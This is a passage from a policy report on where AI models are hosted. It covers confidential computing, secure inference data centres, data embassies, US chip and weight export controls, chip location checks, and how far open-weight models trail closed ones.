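For now, the remedy is to keep attackers out of the building. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way. That is reassuring if the developer trusts the company that employs the guards, but much less so if the developer is worried about A's government, which can order the guards to let its people in.

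RAND recommends confidential computing for models that need one of its two highest security levels, but wants the hardware to resist physical attacks too. Intel's and AMD's statements suggest that ordinary commercial servers don't. These servers may still be good enough for the hospital's model if its weights aren't especially dangerous and A would lose more than it gained by stealing them.

Country A also has to trust the chipmaker. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that in these systems one company runs the chip and another, the chipmaker, secures it. The proof that nobody is reading the hospital's notes therefore depends on a signature from Intel, AMD or Nvidia. That may not reassure a government that wants local hosting because it distrusts American companies.

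The protection also covers the weights only while they are inside the protected environment. An unencrypted backup at the developer's headquarters would expose them, as would a loader that leaked them through its normal connection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks confidential computing fourth in importance, argues that it has to cover everything from when a prompt arrives to when the answer is delivered.

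### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026 RAND published a strategy for secure inference data centres, buildings that could protect a finished model from the most capable states. These centres would use three main methods to keep the weights in.

One safeguard is to partition the system, so that an intruder who breaks into the part that receives requests doesn't automatically reach the part that holds the weights. Another is a data diode, a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, for example because one end has a light transmitter and the other only a receiver. If requests entered through such a link, nobody could use that link to pull the weights out.

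The answers still have to leave the system, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in them. RAND therefore wants formally verified protocols to govern what passes between the partitions. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component meets its specification. This is easier with simple components, and RAND's design includes as few features as possible, down to the circuits.

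RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most customers. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. At the hospital, a model hosted at such a site could probably draft a letter from a doctor's notes, but might not be able to look up a drug on the web or query the pharmacy's database. Installing a new version of the model or fixing a software flaw would be a major undertaking. A's own inspectors might also find it hard to get in.

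RAND thinks builders could start now with proven technology, although in 2024 it considered its highest security level out of reach. It is probably more optimistic now in large part because the task is narrower, since a site that only runs finished models doesn't need researchers who change the software every day.

If such a building stood in A, its protection would also depend on who ran it. If the developer's own staff ran it, they could keep the weights and keys from others and switch the model off, but A's government could still cut the electricity, seize the machines or arrest the staff. If A's government ran it, the developer would be relying on the same government the building was meant to keep out.

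### What vendors sell as sovereign AI

Most governments that buy "sovereign AI" get a sovereign cloud. Meinhardt and colleagues sort those offered by Amazon, Google and Microsoft into three types, which differ in who controls a closed model.

| Offering | Who holds the weights | Who holds the keys | Who can switch the model off | What the host state can seize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional hosting | The American cloud company | The customer can hold the keys to its data, but not to the weights | The cloud company or the developer | Machines with a working copy |
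| Cloud run by a local partner | The partner, on American technology | Depends on the contract | The partner; the developer too, if it controls the weights' key | The same machines, and it can give the partner's staff orders |
| Disconnected system on site | The customer or a local contractor | Depends on the contract | Local staff; the supplier can end updates and repairs | The whole system, which it may already own |

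Anthropic and OpenAI both offer regional hosting, which is the easiest way to get a leading closed model but leaves American companies in charge. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues treat these promises as an admission that the services are still exposed to American law.

Fewer closed models are offered through a local operator. The best-known plan is OpenAI for Germany, a public-sector service that OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced for 2026 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI and SAP to Launch 'OpenAI for Germany' in 2026*). SAP also said it would expand its subsidiary Delos Cloud to 4,000 AI chips, according to TechRadar's *Germany is getting its own sovereign version of OpenAI*. Delos runs on Microsoft's technology, so its German operators will still need American software updates.

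On-site systems have become more common during 2026. Google already offered its Gemini models on fully disconnected machines that it supplies. In April it added a preview of its faster Flash models that runs on customers' own hardware, with Google managing the software over a connection (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were becoming available in customers' own data centres through Amazon. This puts the weights on the customer's premises, but Amazon manages the service that provides the models, so the customer doesn't necessarily control the weights.

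A fully disconnected system best protects the hospital against a sudden cut-off, because the developer can't reach it. Thieves also can't send the weights out over a network. But a complete copy of the model then sits in a building the developer doesn't control, which makes confidential computing more necessary and easier to attack. Meinhardt and colleagues add that outsiders can't easily tell how disconnected these systems are, partly because many are classified. They warn that European defence agencies may still be exposed to a "kill switch" because their systems depend heavily on American suppliers.

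OpenAI's programme for national governments, OpenAI for Countries, had 18 public projects by June 2026. It offers local data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to local languages, but customers can't inspect or modify the models. A supplier can also pull out for its own reasons, without any order from Washington, as OpenAI did when it shelved its British data centre project.

Nvidia instead offers ready-made data centres, often run by telecoms companies, and open-weight models to run on them. By June it had helped to set up these "AI factories" in 25 countries. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open models, which need no key from abroad, although a country might have to accept a weaker model.

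### Embassies for data

A country can also keep the machines abroad but change whose law applies to them. Estonia does this with its backup of state records in Luxembourg, under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017. This "data embassy" has immunity similar to a diplomatic mission's, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search it without Estonia's consent.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company, proposes extending this idea from backups to AI computing. A country short of land or electricity could use chips abroad while its own law governed the work. Each pair of countries would work out the details, which should include who may see the data, how to resolve disputes and how to move the work elsewhere. A joint commission could review the access records, and the host could promise not to take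 back computing capacity when its own demand surged.

Some hosts offer such protection through their own laws instead of a treaty. Bahrain lets foreign customers keep data in designated clouds under their home country's law, and Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that would create three kinds of hub for foreign data and computing. A host can pass such a law faster than it can agree a treaty, but the host could also repeal it without another country's consent.

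For closed models, an embassy could make a new site unnecessary. Suppose the developer already runs the hospital's model in a well-guarded data centre in B. Country A could rent a sealed section of that building, where A's law would protect the patients' notes, and the weights would stay in B. But B's government could still order the developer to stop the service, because the embassy's immunity protects the premises and not the company. A would need a separate promise from B not to give such an order.

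The developer might prefer the reverse, a site in A that A's police are not allowed to enter. The weights would be safer there, but A would give up inspections, which were one of its reasons for wanting the model hosted at home.

Immunity depends on the host keeping its word, because the host's police can still physically enter the building. In April 2024, Ecuadorian police broke into Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president, despite a treaty that protects embassies almost everywhere. Mexico cut off relations and sued at the International Court of Justice, but Ecuador kept him in custody.

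Such raids are rare, partly because every government has embassies to protect. A country that hosts data embassies but has none of its own abroad has less reason to fear retaliation in kind. The host could also copy a file in secret, and returning the disks wouldn't undo the theft.

If a host country breaks its promise of immunity, encryption makes the breach much less harmful for stored records. As long as Estonia keeps the keys at home, police who raid its servers in Luxembourg get only encrypted disks. A running model is more exposed because its weights are decrypted in memory. Staff who saw the police coming could cut the power, which would erase the working copy but also stop the hospital's service. Immunity is therefore most useful for backups held by a close ally, and much less useful for protecting a valuable model from a host government that badly wants it.

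Nor does it stop missiles: Bahrain's law was in force when Iran attacked Amazon's data centres there.

### The arrangements and the four harms

The table assumes the hospital is in A and uses a closed model from B. It shows how each arrangement affects the four harms the hospital and its supplier face.

| Arrangement | A foreign government reads the notes | The provider or its home state cuts the hospital off | Someone steals the weights | The data centre is destroyed |
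|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional hosting in A | Still possible, because the foreign company controls the data | Still possible within hours | One more ordinary site to guard | The provider can move the work abroad if A allows it |
| Cloud in A run by a local partner | Harder, if the foreign supplier has no access | Depends on who holds the weights' key; updates can stop | More local staff near the weights | Depends on whether the partner has other sites |
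| Disconnected system in A | Very hard from a distance | The model can keep running until parts or licences run out | No network route out, but a full copy on site | The service stops unless there is a second system |
| Confidential computing in A, with the key in B | Hard, if the hardware and software checks hold | The developer can refuse the key at the next restart | Good protection from hackers, weak against whoever has the machine | Encrypted copies of the weights are safer to keep abroad |
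| Secure inference data centre in A | Hard for outsiders | Depends on who holds the key | The strongest protection from foreign spies; A's police could still enter | An expensive building that is hard to replace |
| Digital embassy in a third country | The host promises not to look; B can still put pressure on the company | B isn't bound by the host's promise | One more site, protected by law as well as by guards | The copy abroad survives an attack on A |

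## How do hosting rules and export controls affect each other?

Most of these arrangements also need country B's permission, because the weights or chips have to leave B before anyone can use them in A. If B forbids its companies to send weights abroad, the export control can act as a hosting rule by keeping the weights in B. American controls matter most, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and develop many of the leading closed models. In January 2025 the United States announced worldwide export controls on AI chips and the weights of leading closed models.

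### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" a week before Joe Biden left office. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says the framework is meant to reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and the largest groups of chips.

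The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. It also added model weights to the list of controlled goods, under the code ECCN 4E091. The code covered closed weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. At typical efficiency, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about four months to do that many operations. Open weights were exempt, as were closed weights whose training had used less computation than a developer would need to match the best open model. As open models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed ones.

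The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), archived in full by AGORA, sorted companies into three groups, mainly by the country where they or their parent companies were headquartered.

| Headquarters | Advanced chips | Controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Germany | Few limits within these countries | Allowed without an individual licence at a secure site, even in most other countries |
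| Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE | A quota for each country, equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027 | BIS would normally refuse a licence |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | BIS would normally refuse a licence | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

A country in the middle row could double its quota by giving the US government assurances about security. Companies that BIS had approved in advance got separate, larger quotas.

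The American rule on weights depended more on who owned the data centre than on where it was. An American company could have kept its best model in its own data centre in Nairobi, but a Kenyan company would normally have been refused the same weights, even for a data centre in London. Kenya could therefore have required local hosting without conflicting with the rule, as long as it accepted a foreign operator.

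The American list of partners would have divided the EU, because it included only ten of the 27 members. A French cloud company could have run an American closed model in Warsaw, but a Polish one would have needed a licence that BIS would normally have refused. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act treats both companies as European. The American rule and the Act never operated together, but a future American control could divide the EU in the same way.

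An independent assessor had to check the sites every year against the US government's standard for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. Weights had to be kept on machines that no other organisation used, in rooms without windows, with a constant guard patrol or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. If a connection was fast enough to extract the whole model within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to narrow functions such as answering requests. For a two-terabyte model, this would have applied to any connection faster than about one megabit a second.

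Approved companies also needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". The text made no exception for a host state's police, even if they had a court order. The plan that an operator in A had promised to B could therefore have been illegal in A.

Training a model at home wouldn't have freed a country from the rule either, because it covered weights trained outside the United States on controlled chips, which included Nvidia's best. If the UAE had trained a large closed model on these chips in Abu Dhabi, it would have needed American permission to give the weights to a hospital in Kenya. It could have avoided this by publishing the weights, because the rule exempted weights that were intentionally published.

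Companies never had to comply with most of this rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before its main obligations were due to take effect, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. BIS formally withdrew most of the rule on 19 November 2026 and deleted ECCN 4E091. American law now has no general licence requirement written for model weights, but Commerce can still impose one on particular models by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

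### One million chips

The rule also limited the share of its computing power that an approved company could put abroad. Suppose an American cloud company owns one million identical chips and has BIS approval to build data centres around the world.

| Limit | Share of its computing power | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| Maximum outside the United States and its 18 partners | 25% | 250,000 |
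| Maximum in any one of those other countries | 7% | 70,000 |

The first limit was a hosting rule for half the company's chips. To use its full allowance of 250,000 chips outside the partner countries, the company would have had to build in at least four non-partner countries, because three could hold only 210,000. If India had required local inference and demand there had grown to 100,000 chips, the company would have had to expand its total to about 1.43 million to meet that demand. The calculation is rougher for a real company, because the rule counted computing power rather than chips, and newer chips are more powerful.

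Approved companies also couldn't train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 outside the partner countries without permission. They could adapt a finished model there, using up to 25% of the computation originally used to train it, and could sell access to it for inference. The hospital in A could therefore have used the model over a network, or from a local data centre owned by an approved company.

### A hosting duty and a refused licence

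Suppose country A requires its hospitals' AI to run in A under a local operator, and country B adopts an export control like ECCN 4E091. A developer in B applies for a licence to send its model's weights to A, and B refuses. The developer has several options, but none fully satisfies both governments.

| What the developer does | Does it satisfy A? | Does it satisfy B? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model in A at a site its own company controls | Only if A drops the demand for a local operator | Probably, if the site is secure |
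| Sends encrypted weights to a local operator and keeps the key | Perhaps | Unclear, because the chips in A have to decrypt them |
| Serves the hospital from B | Only if A grants an exemption | Yes, under a rule like the American one |
| Offers a weaker model that B doesn't control | Yes, if it is good enough | Yes |
| Publishes the weights | Yes | Yes, under a rule like the American one |
| Leaves the market | The rule is obeyed, but the hospital loses the model | Yes |

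The weaker model is probably the best choice for a hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters, because the task doesn't require the most capable AI. But a ministry that needs the best model to find software flaws would have to accept a foreign operator or send its requests to B.

Since 2016, American export rules have not counted storing properly encrypted technology in most countries as an export, provided the company keeps the keys from others. This exception would cover an encrypted backup of a model's weights kept abroad. It is much less clear that it would cover a running model, even inside a protected part of the chip, because the weights are decrypted while the chip uses them.

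The two governments could also negotiate. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company from a country that wasn't a listed partner could qualify for an approved data centre at home if its government reached an arrangement with Washington. For instance, Country A might let B inspect the site, and B would then license the weights. If either government later cancelled the arrangement, the company could lose its approval.

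A developer that can't find a compromise will usually obey B. Its managers live there and could face prison (up to 20 years for wilful breaches of American export law, for example), whereas A can at worst fine a subsidiary and close its market to the developer. No developer is publicly known to have faced this clash over weights. None of the six governments compared earlier has a general rule that weights be hosted locally, and BIS abandoned its export control on weights before anyone had to comply. Similar clashes over chips are more common. Kazakhstan, for example, had to wait for its supercomputer.

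### Why the location of a chip isn't enough

Controlling chips by their location has the same problem as trying to control AI through domestic hosting, because the machines and their users can be in different countries. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

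BIS already considered more than location when someone bought chips. Its headquarters test, reaffirmed on 31 May 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another arms-embargoed country. Supplying a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore requires a licence, just as supplying its parent does. But the test applied only to the company receiving the chips, so it didn't cover a Malaysian company that bought them and rented every one to the same Chinese developer.

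BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes much of this gap. It requires a licence for chips if the parties know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

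Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations on that many chips would take around ten years. The same chips could still serve a finished model to many users, so the threshold limits training more than inference.

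An operator can't avoid the threshold just by splitting a customer's work between two buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. It could avoid the threshold by using sites that don't share work, but large training runs need chips that communicate constantly.

BIS still hasn't declared that using a chip remotely is an export. Instead, it controls the chip itself, including any later transfer or change of use, and relies on the owner wanting more chips in future. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat will worry an operator planning to expand, but it will have little effect on one that has all the chips it wants and is willing to give up its American suppliers. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims about the legality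 of earlier deployments open to challenge.

The same rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, which favours American-owned data centres over local ones. If Malaysia required hospitals to use a locally owned operator, that operator would need a licence for its chips, while an American-owned competitor in Malaysia would be exempt as long as the sale was reported.

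Europe's proposed levels similarly move from requirements about location at level 1 to requirements about ownership at level 3. Although the EU wants to keep out American power and the US wants to keep out Chinese users, both have found that they need to check who controls the machines.

BIS's rule still leaves gaps. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A chip in Texas hasn't been exported, so export rules don't cover it. Operators also have to find out who really owns each customer, and a Chinese developer could hide its ownership behind a company in a third country.

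### Smuggled chips and delayed models

Some restricted chips reach China despite export controls. Nanos and colleagues, at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. That is about a million chips if each one, with its share of the cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts. One piece of evidence is that the servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports exporting to China.

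Most of that gap doesn't by itself prove smuggling. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it shipped the server to, so a legal sale through Malaysia would appear in only one set of figures. The trade category also includes ordinary servers. The prices are more suggestive because machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000, about the price of an AI server. The estimate is hard for others to check because SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind it. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

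The remote access rule already seems to be affecting Chinese developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI had hoped to release a model with about three trillion parameters by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until 2027. Tencent and Alibaba have also warned of delays, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

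The forecasts about Moonshot and Z.AI come from anonymous sources, and a company may exaggerate the effect of a rule it wants relaxed. American developers' defences against distillation had already held up Z.AI's model, so the rule isn't responsible for the whole delay. Still, losing thousands of rented chips would very likely make some difference. Kok and colleagues also find that China is pushing harder for self-reliance, which could make later American controls less effective.

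Congress may soon write similar controls into law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put three export control bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, the last senator who had to approve their inclusion did so (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Both chambers still have to pass the final text.

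The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act is more relevant to hosting rules because it would require a way to check where exported chips are.

### How to find out where a chip is

The simplest check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and have to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip.

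If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. It can't be in China, since even the southern island of Hainan is nearly twice as far away. A smuggler in China could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make the answer arrive sooner. Servers in several cities can narrow the area further.

An answer that takes 30 milliseconds is much less informative, because the chip could be 3,000 kilometres away in southern China or in Malaysia on a slow connection. A switched-off chip doesn't answer, and it may have been stolen or be sitting in a warehouse. The check is also too coarse for small countries. Luxembourg is only about 80 kilometres long, so a chip that answers within one millisecond could still be in Germany, France or Belgium.

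The method depends on the secret key staying in the chip. A thief who extracted the key could use a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Physical attacks have broken attestation on recent hardware, so a determined thief might be able to do something like this.

Even a perfect location check would not have exposed how the rented chips were used. All of them could have been in Malaysia, where they were licensed to be, while they trained a model for a developer in Beijing. A government needs the operator's customer records to learn who is using a chip and for what.

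The Diffusion Rule had already suggested this method, using "ping times to nearby secure servers" to confirm that chips were still in the approved country. A March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act requires some security mechanism on exported chips within a year, but lets the Commerce Department choose among location checks, regular on-site audits and other methods. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" audits could give companies time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, but random visits would largely answer it.

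Faisal reports that on 30 November, without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits.

Country A's health regulator, which had no way to prove which chips had answered the hospital's requests, could use location checks too. A timed signature would show that a particular chip was close to A's capital. The regulator would also need proof that this chip had run the model, which confidential computing could provide. If A's territory is large enough, the signature and that proof together would be much better evidence than a provider's log.

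But the same check can alarm the host state. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers called for location tracking. A chip that reports only its location can't reveal patients' notes or switch itself off. But unless it can inspect the code, a government that already fears an American kill switch may doubt that the software only reports location.

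### How the United States sells sovereignty

The US government also tries to persuade other governments that they can have sovereign AI by buying it from American companies. In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, which lets groups of American companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and software for foreign buyers and compete for federal support. The administration says that "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best in class technology".

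*American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that this won't convince buyers. The think tank wants the programme to subsidise confidential computing for sensitive work such as health care and finance, because the price can deter poorer countries. It also wants American companies to offer open-weight models that have passed tests for dangerous capabilities, and to work with local firms. In Honduras, for example, the American company MeetKai supplied a national AI platform through the state telecoms company, Hondutel.

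CNAS accepts local data centres for the most sensitive work but warns governments against hosting everything domestically, citing the Iranian strikes in the Gulf. It suggests redefining sovereignty as "continuity under crisis". That is a good standard for judging a backup, but two months later the American government itself interrupted access by suspending Anthropic's models. Confidential computing wouldn't have helped, because it hides a customer's data but doesn't guarantee access to the model. Of the measures in the proposal, only the open-weight models would have kept working without American permission.

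Washington has asked Gulf states for commitments in return for exporting large amounts of computing power to them. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate data centres there. The UAE promised to align its security rules with America's, to prevent anyone from diverting the chips, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

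Governments haven't published the full terms of these deals, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. The outline resembles the bargain in the Diffusion Rule, but each country negotiates its own deal instead of following a worldwide formula. The UAE gets data centres on its territory and may own the buildings, while the US government keeps influence over the operators and future chip deliveries. Chips for the Gulf still need export licences, so the Commerce Department can add conditions to each new shipment.

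Such a deal could let an Emirati hospital comply with the law that requires patients' notes to stay in the country, but it wouldn't rule out an American cut-off.

### When exported compute is easier to control

Supporters of exporting chips argue that the United States has more control over a country that depends on American technology than over one that buys from China. Critics answer that someone can smuggle, rent out or seize any chip sent abroad. Either side can be right, depending on which company runs the chips and whether it still needs something from the US government.

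Suppose B allows the sale of 70,000 chips to A. If one American cloud company installs them all on a single campus, B can check them fairly easily. An inspector can count the chips in a few visits, location checks can confirm that they haven't moved, and the company has to tell B who its customers are. The company also has reasons to be honest, because it will want newer chips next year and its managers can go to prison in B for lying.

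If forty local companies buy the same chips through resellers, B has forty sets of records to check. Some buyers may go bankrupt or sell their machines, and inspectors will need A's permission to enter the buildings. They could mistake a few missing servers for ordinary breakdowns. A hosting rule that requires local ownership moves computing power towards this second situation, unless A agrees to help with the checks.

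Leverage also weakens after the chips are delivered. If an operator normally replaces a fifth of its chips each year, a ban on new sales leaves it with about 80% of its computing power after one year and 40% after three. That is a serious threat to a company competing to offer the latest models, but a ministry that only needs to run the same model for a few years could tolerate it, particularly if it had stored spare parts.

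A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia gets computing power that the United States didn't want it to have, but Washington can threaten the operator's future supply, as BIS is now doing. Once a smuggled chip is running in Shenzhen, neither BIS nor Nvidia can do much about it. If the new rule pushes developers from renting to smuggling, the United States will lose some of its ability to watch and interrupt their work. The rule may still benefit the United States overall if those developers end up with far fewer chips in total. Its first months won't show whether it does, because some developers will keep using existing capacity until the February deadline.

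Weights are harder to control than chips after export. Country B can count chips, and chips eventually wear out, but a copied file does not. If B lets country A host a closed model, it has good reason to be stricter about who holds the weights than about who owns the building or the chips. A could own the data centre and run its own checks on the model's work, while the developer kept the key to the weights. Both governments might accept this for ordinary hospital work. A government that fears being cut off would still want the key, and B would be least willing to allow that for the most capable models.

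## Do hosting rules slow or speed the spread of dangerous capabilities?

If countries A and B can't agree on who holds the key to a closed model, the hospital in A still needs a model that can run inside the country, and it will probably download an open-weight one. If many buyers do the same, it could affect who ends up with dangerous capabilities. Hosting rules might also lead governments to develop their own models or race each other, or they might keep dangerous weights in the country that made them.

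The worry is that general-purpose models that are good at harmless tasks such as drafting discharge letters can increasingly also find software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon.

### The appeal of open weights

Open-weight models suit hosting rules well because a hospital, for example, can run one on its own machines and nobody abroad can switch it off. The London think tank Chatham House considers foreign open models a much better basis for public-interest AI than foreign closed ones, although it still counts them as a form of dependence.

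But nobody can recall an open model either, and its users can remove its safeguards. Some open models have few safeguards to begin with. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from Z.ai, offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve peaceful or harmful ends. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

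### How far behind open models are

How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

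The estimated lag differs on other general tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the tests with private questions are probably a better guide.

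Cybersecurity tests are more relevant to dangerous capabilities. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, with a score of 160. It scored between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a similar lag for slightly older open models. The lag had been longer through most of 2025, at six to ten months.

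| Measured by | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, an attacker who can't get today's best closed model will be able to download an equally capable one in June or July 2027. The true lag is probably longer, because the leading developers have stronger models they haven't released.

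Models that are months behind can still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. The model studied security patches that hadn't yet reached users, worked out which flaws they fixed, and wrote code to exploit them.

### Who switched, and why

Buyers have moved towards open models in 2026, but hosting rules don't seem to be the main reason. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to many models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*.

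Chinese models took the lead in call volume on OpenRouter in late April, more than six weeks before the suspension of Anthropic's models began on 12 June. That date comes from counting back 30 weeks from the week that ended on 22 November, which Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) covers. Price is a more likely explanation than the suspension for the early part of the shift, since closed models were getting more expensive to use and many of the Chinese ones are open and cheap.

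The suspension may still have sped up the spread of dangerous capabilities. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the suspension had raised doubts about the reliability of American AI and created an opening for Chinese developers. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, told Hürriyet Daily News that large companies no longer buy from just one developer. Buying from several is a sensible response to a cut-off and doesn't require a hosting rule.

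By November, six of the nine most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, up from one a year earlier, according to 刘 (2026), *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, the Chinese original of the Yicai article. Those six handled 111 trillion of one week's 210 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often a short word each), while the three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion.

According to the article, OpenRouter's figures aren't global market shares, because they leave out developers' own services, the big cloud platforms and private copies. American models also still earn more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on writing code, against 10% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The figures also can't show how many organisations switched to comply with a hosting rule, because a hospital running a model on its own computers doesn't send requests through OpenRouter.

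Hosting rules probably force few buyers to switch for now. American developers already offer local inference in Europe and the Emirates, and their closed models could still qualify at the two lowest levels of the EU's proposed act. The pressure to switch is greater in small countries where no developer thinks a data centre is worthwhile, and in countries where the law requires an operator that the developer won't trust with its weights. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, predicts that many governments will combine foreign models with a domestic fallback, which could be an adapted open model. The memo draws on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment.

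A hospital that downloads an open model such as Kimi doesn't make it more available to criminals, who could already download it. Switching to open models spreads dangerous capabilities only indirectly. Wider use can attract investors and paying customers for the companies that release these models, which helps fund the next release. This financial effect is weaker than usage figures suggest, because a hospital that runs a free download may pay the developer nothing. Wider use also makes open models harder to restrict, because a government whose hospitals depend on them will hesitate to support a ban.

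### Three national programmes

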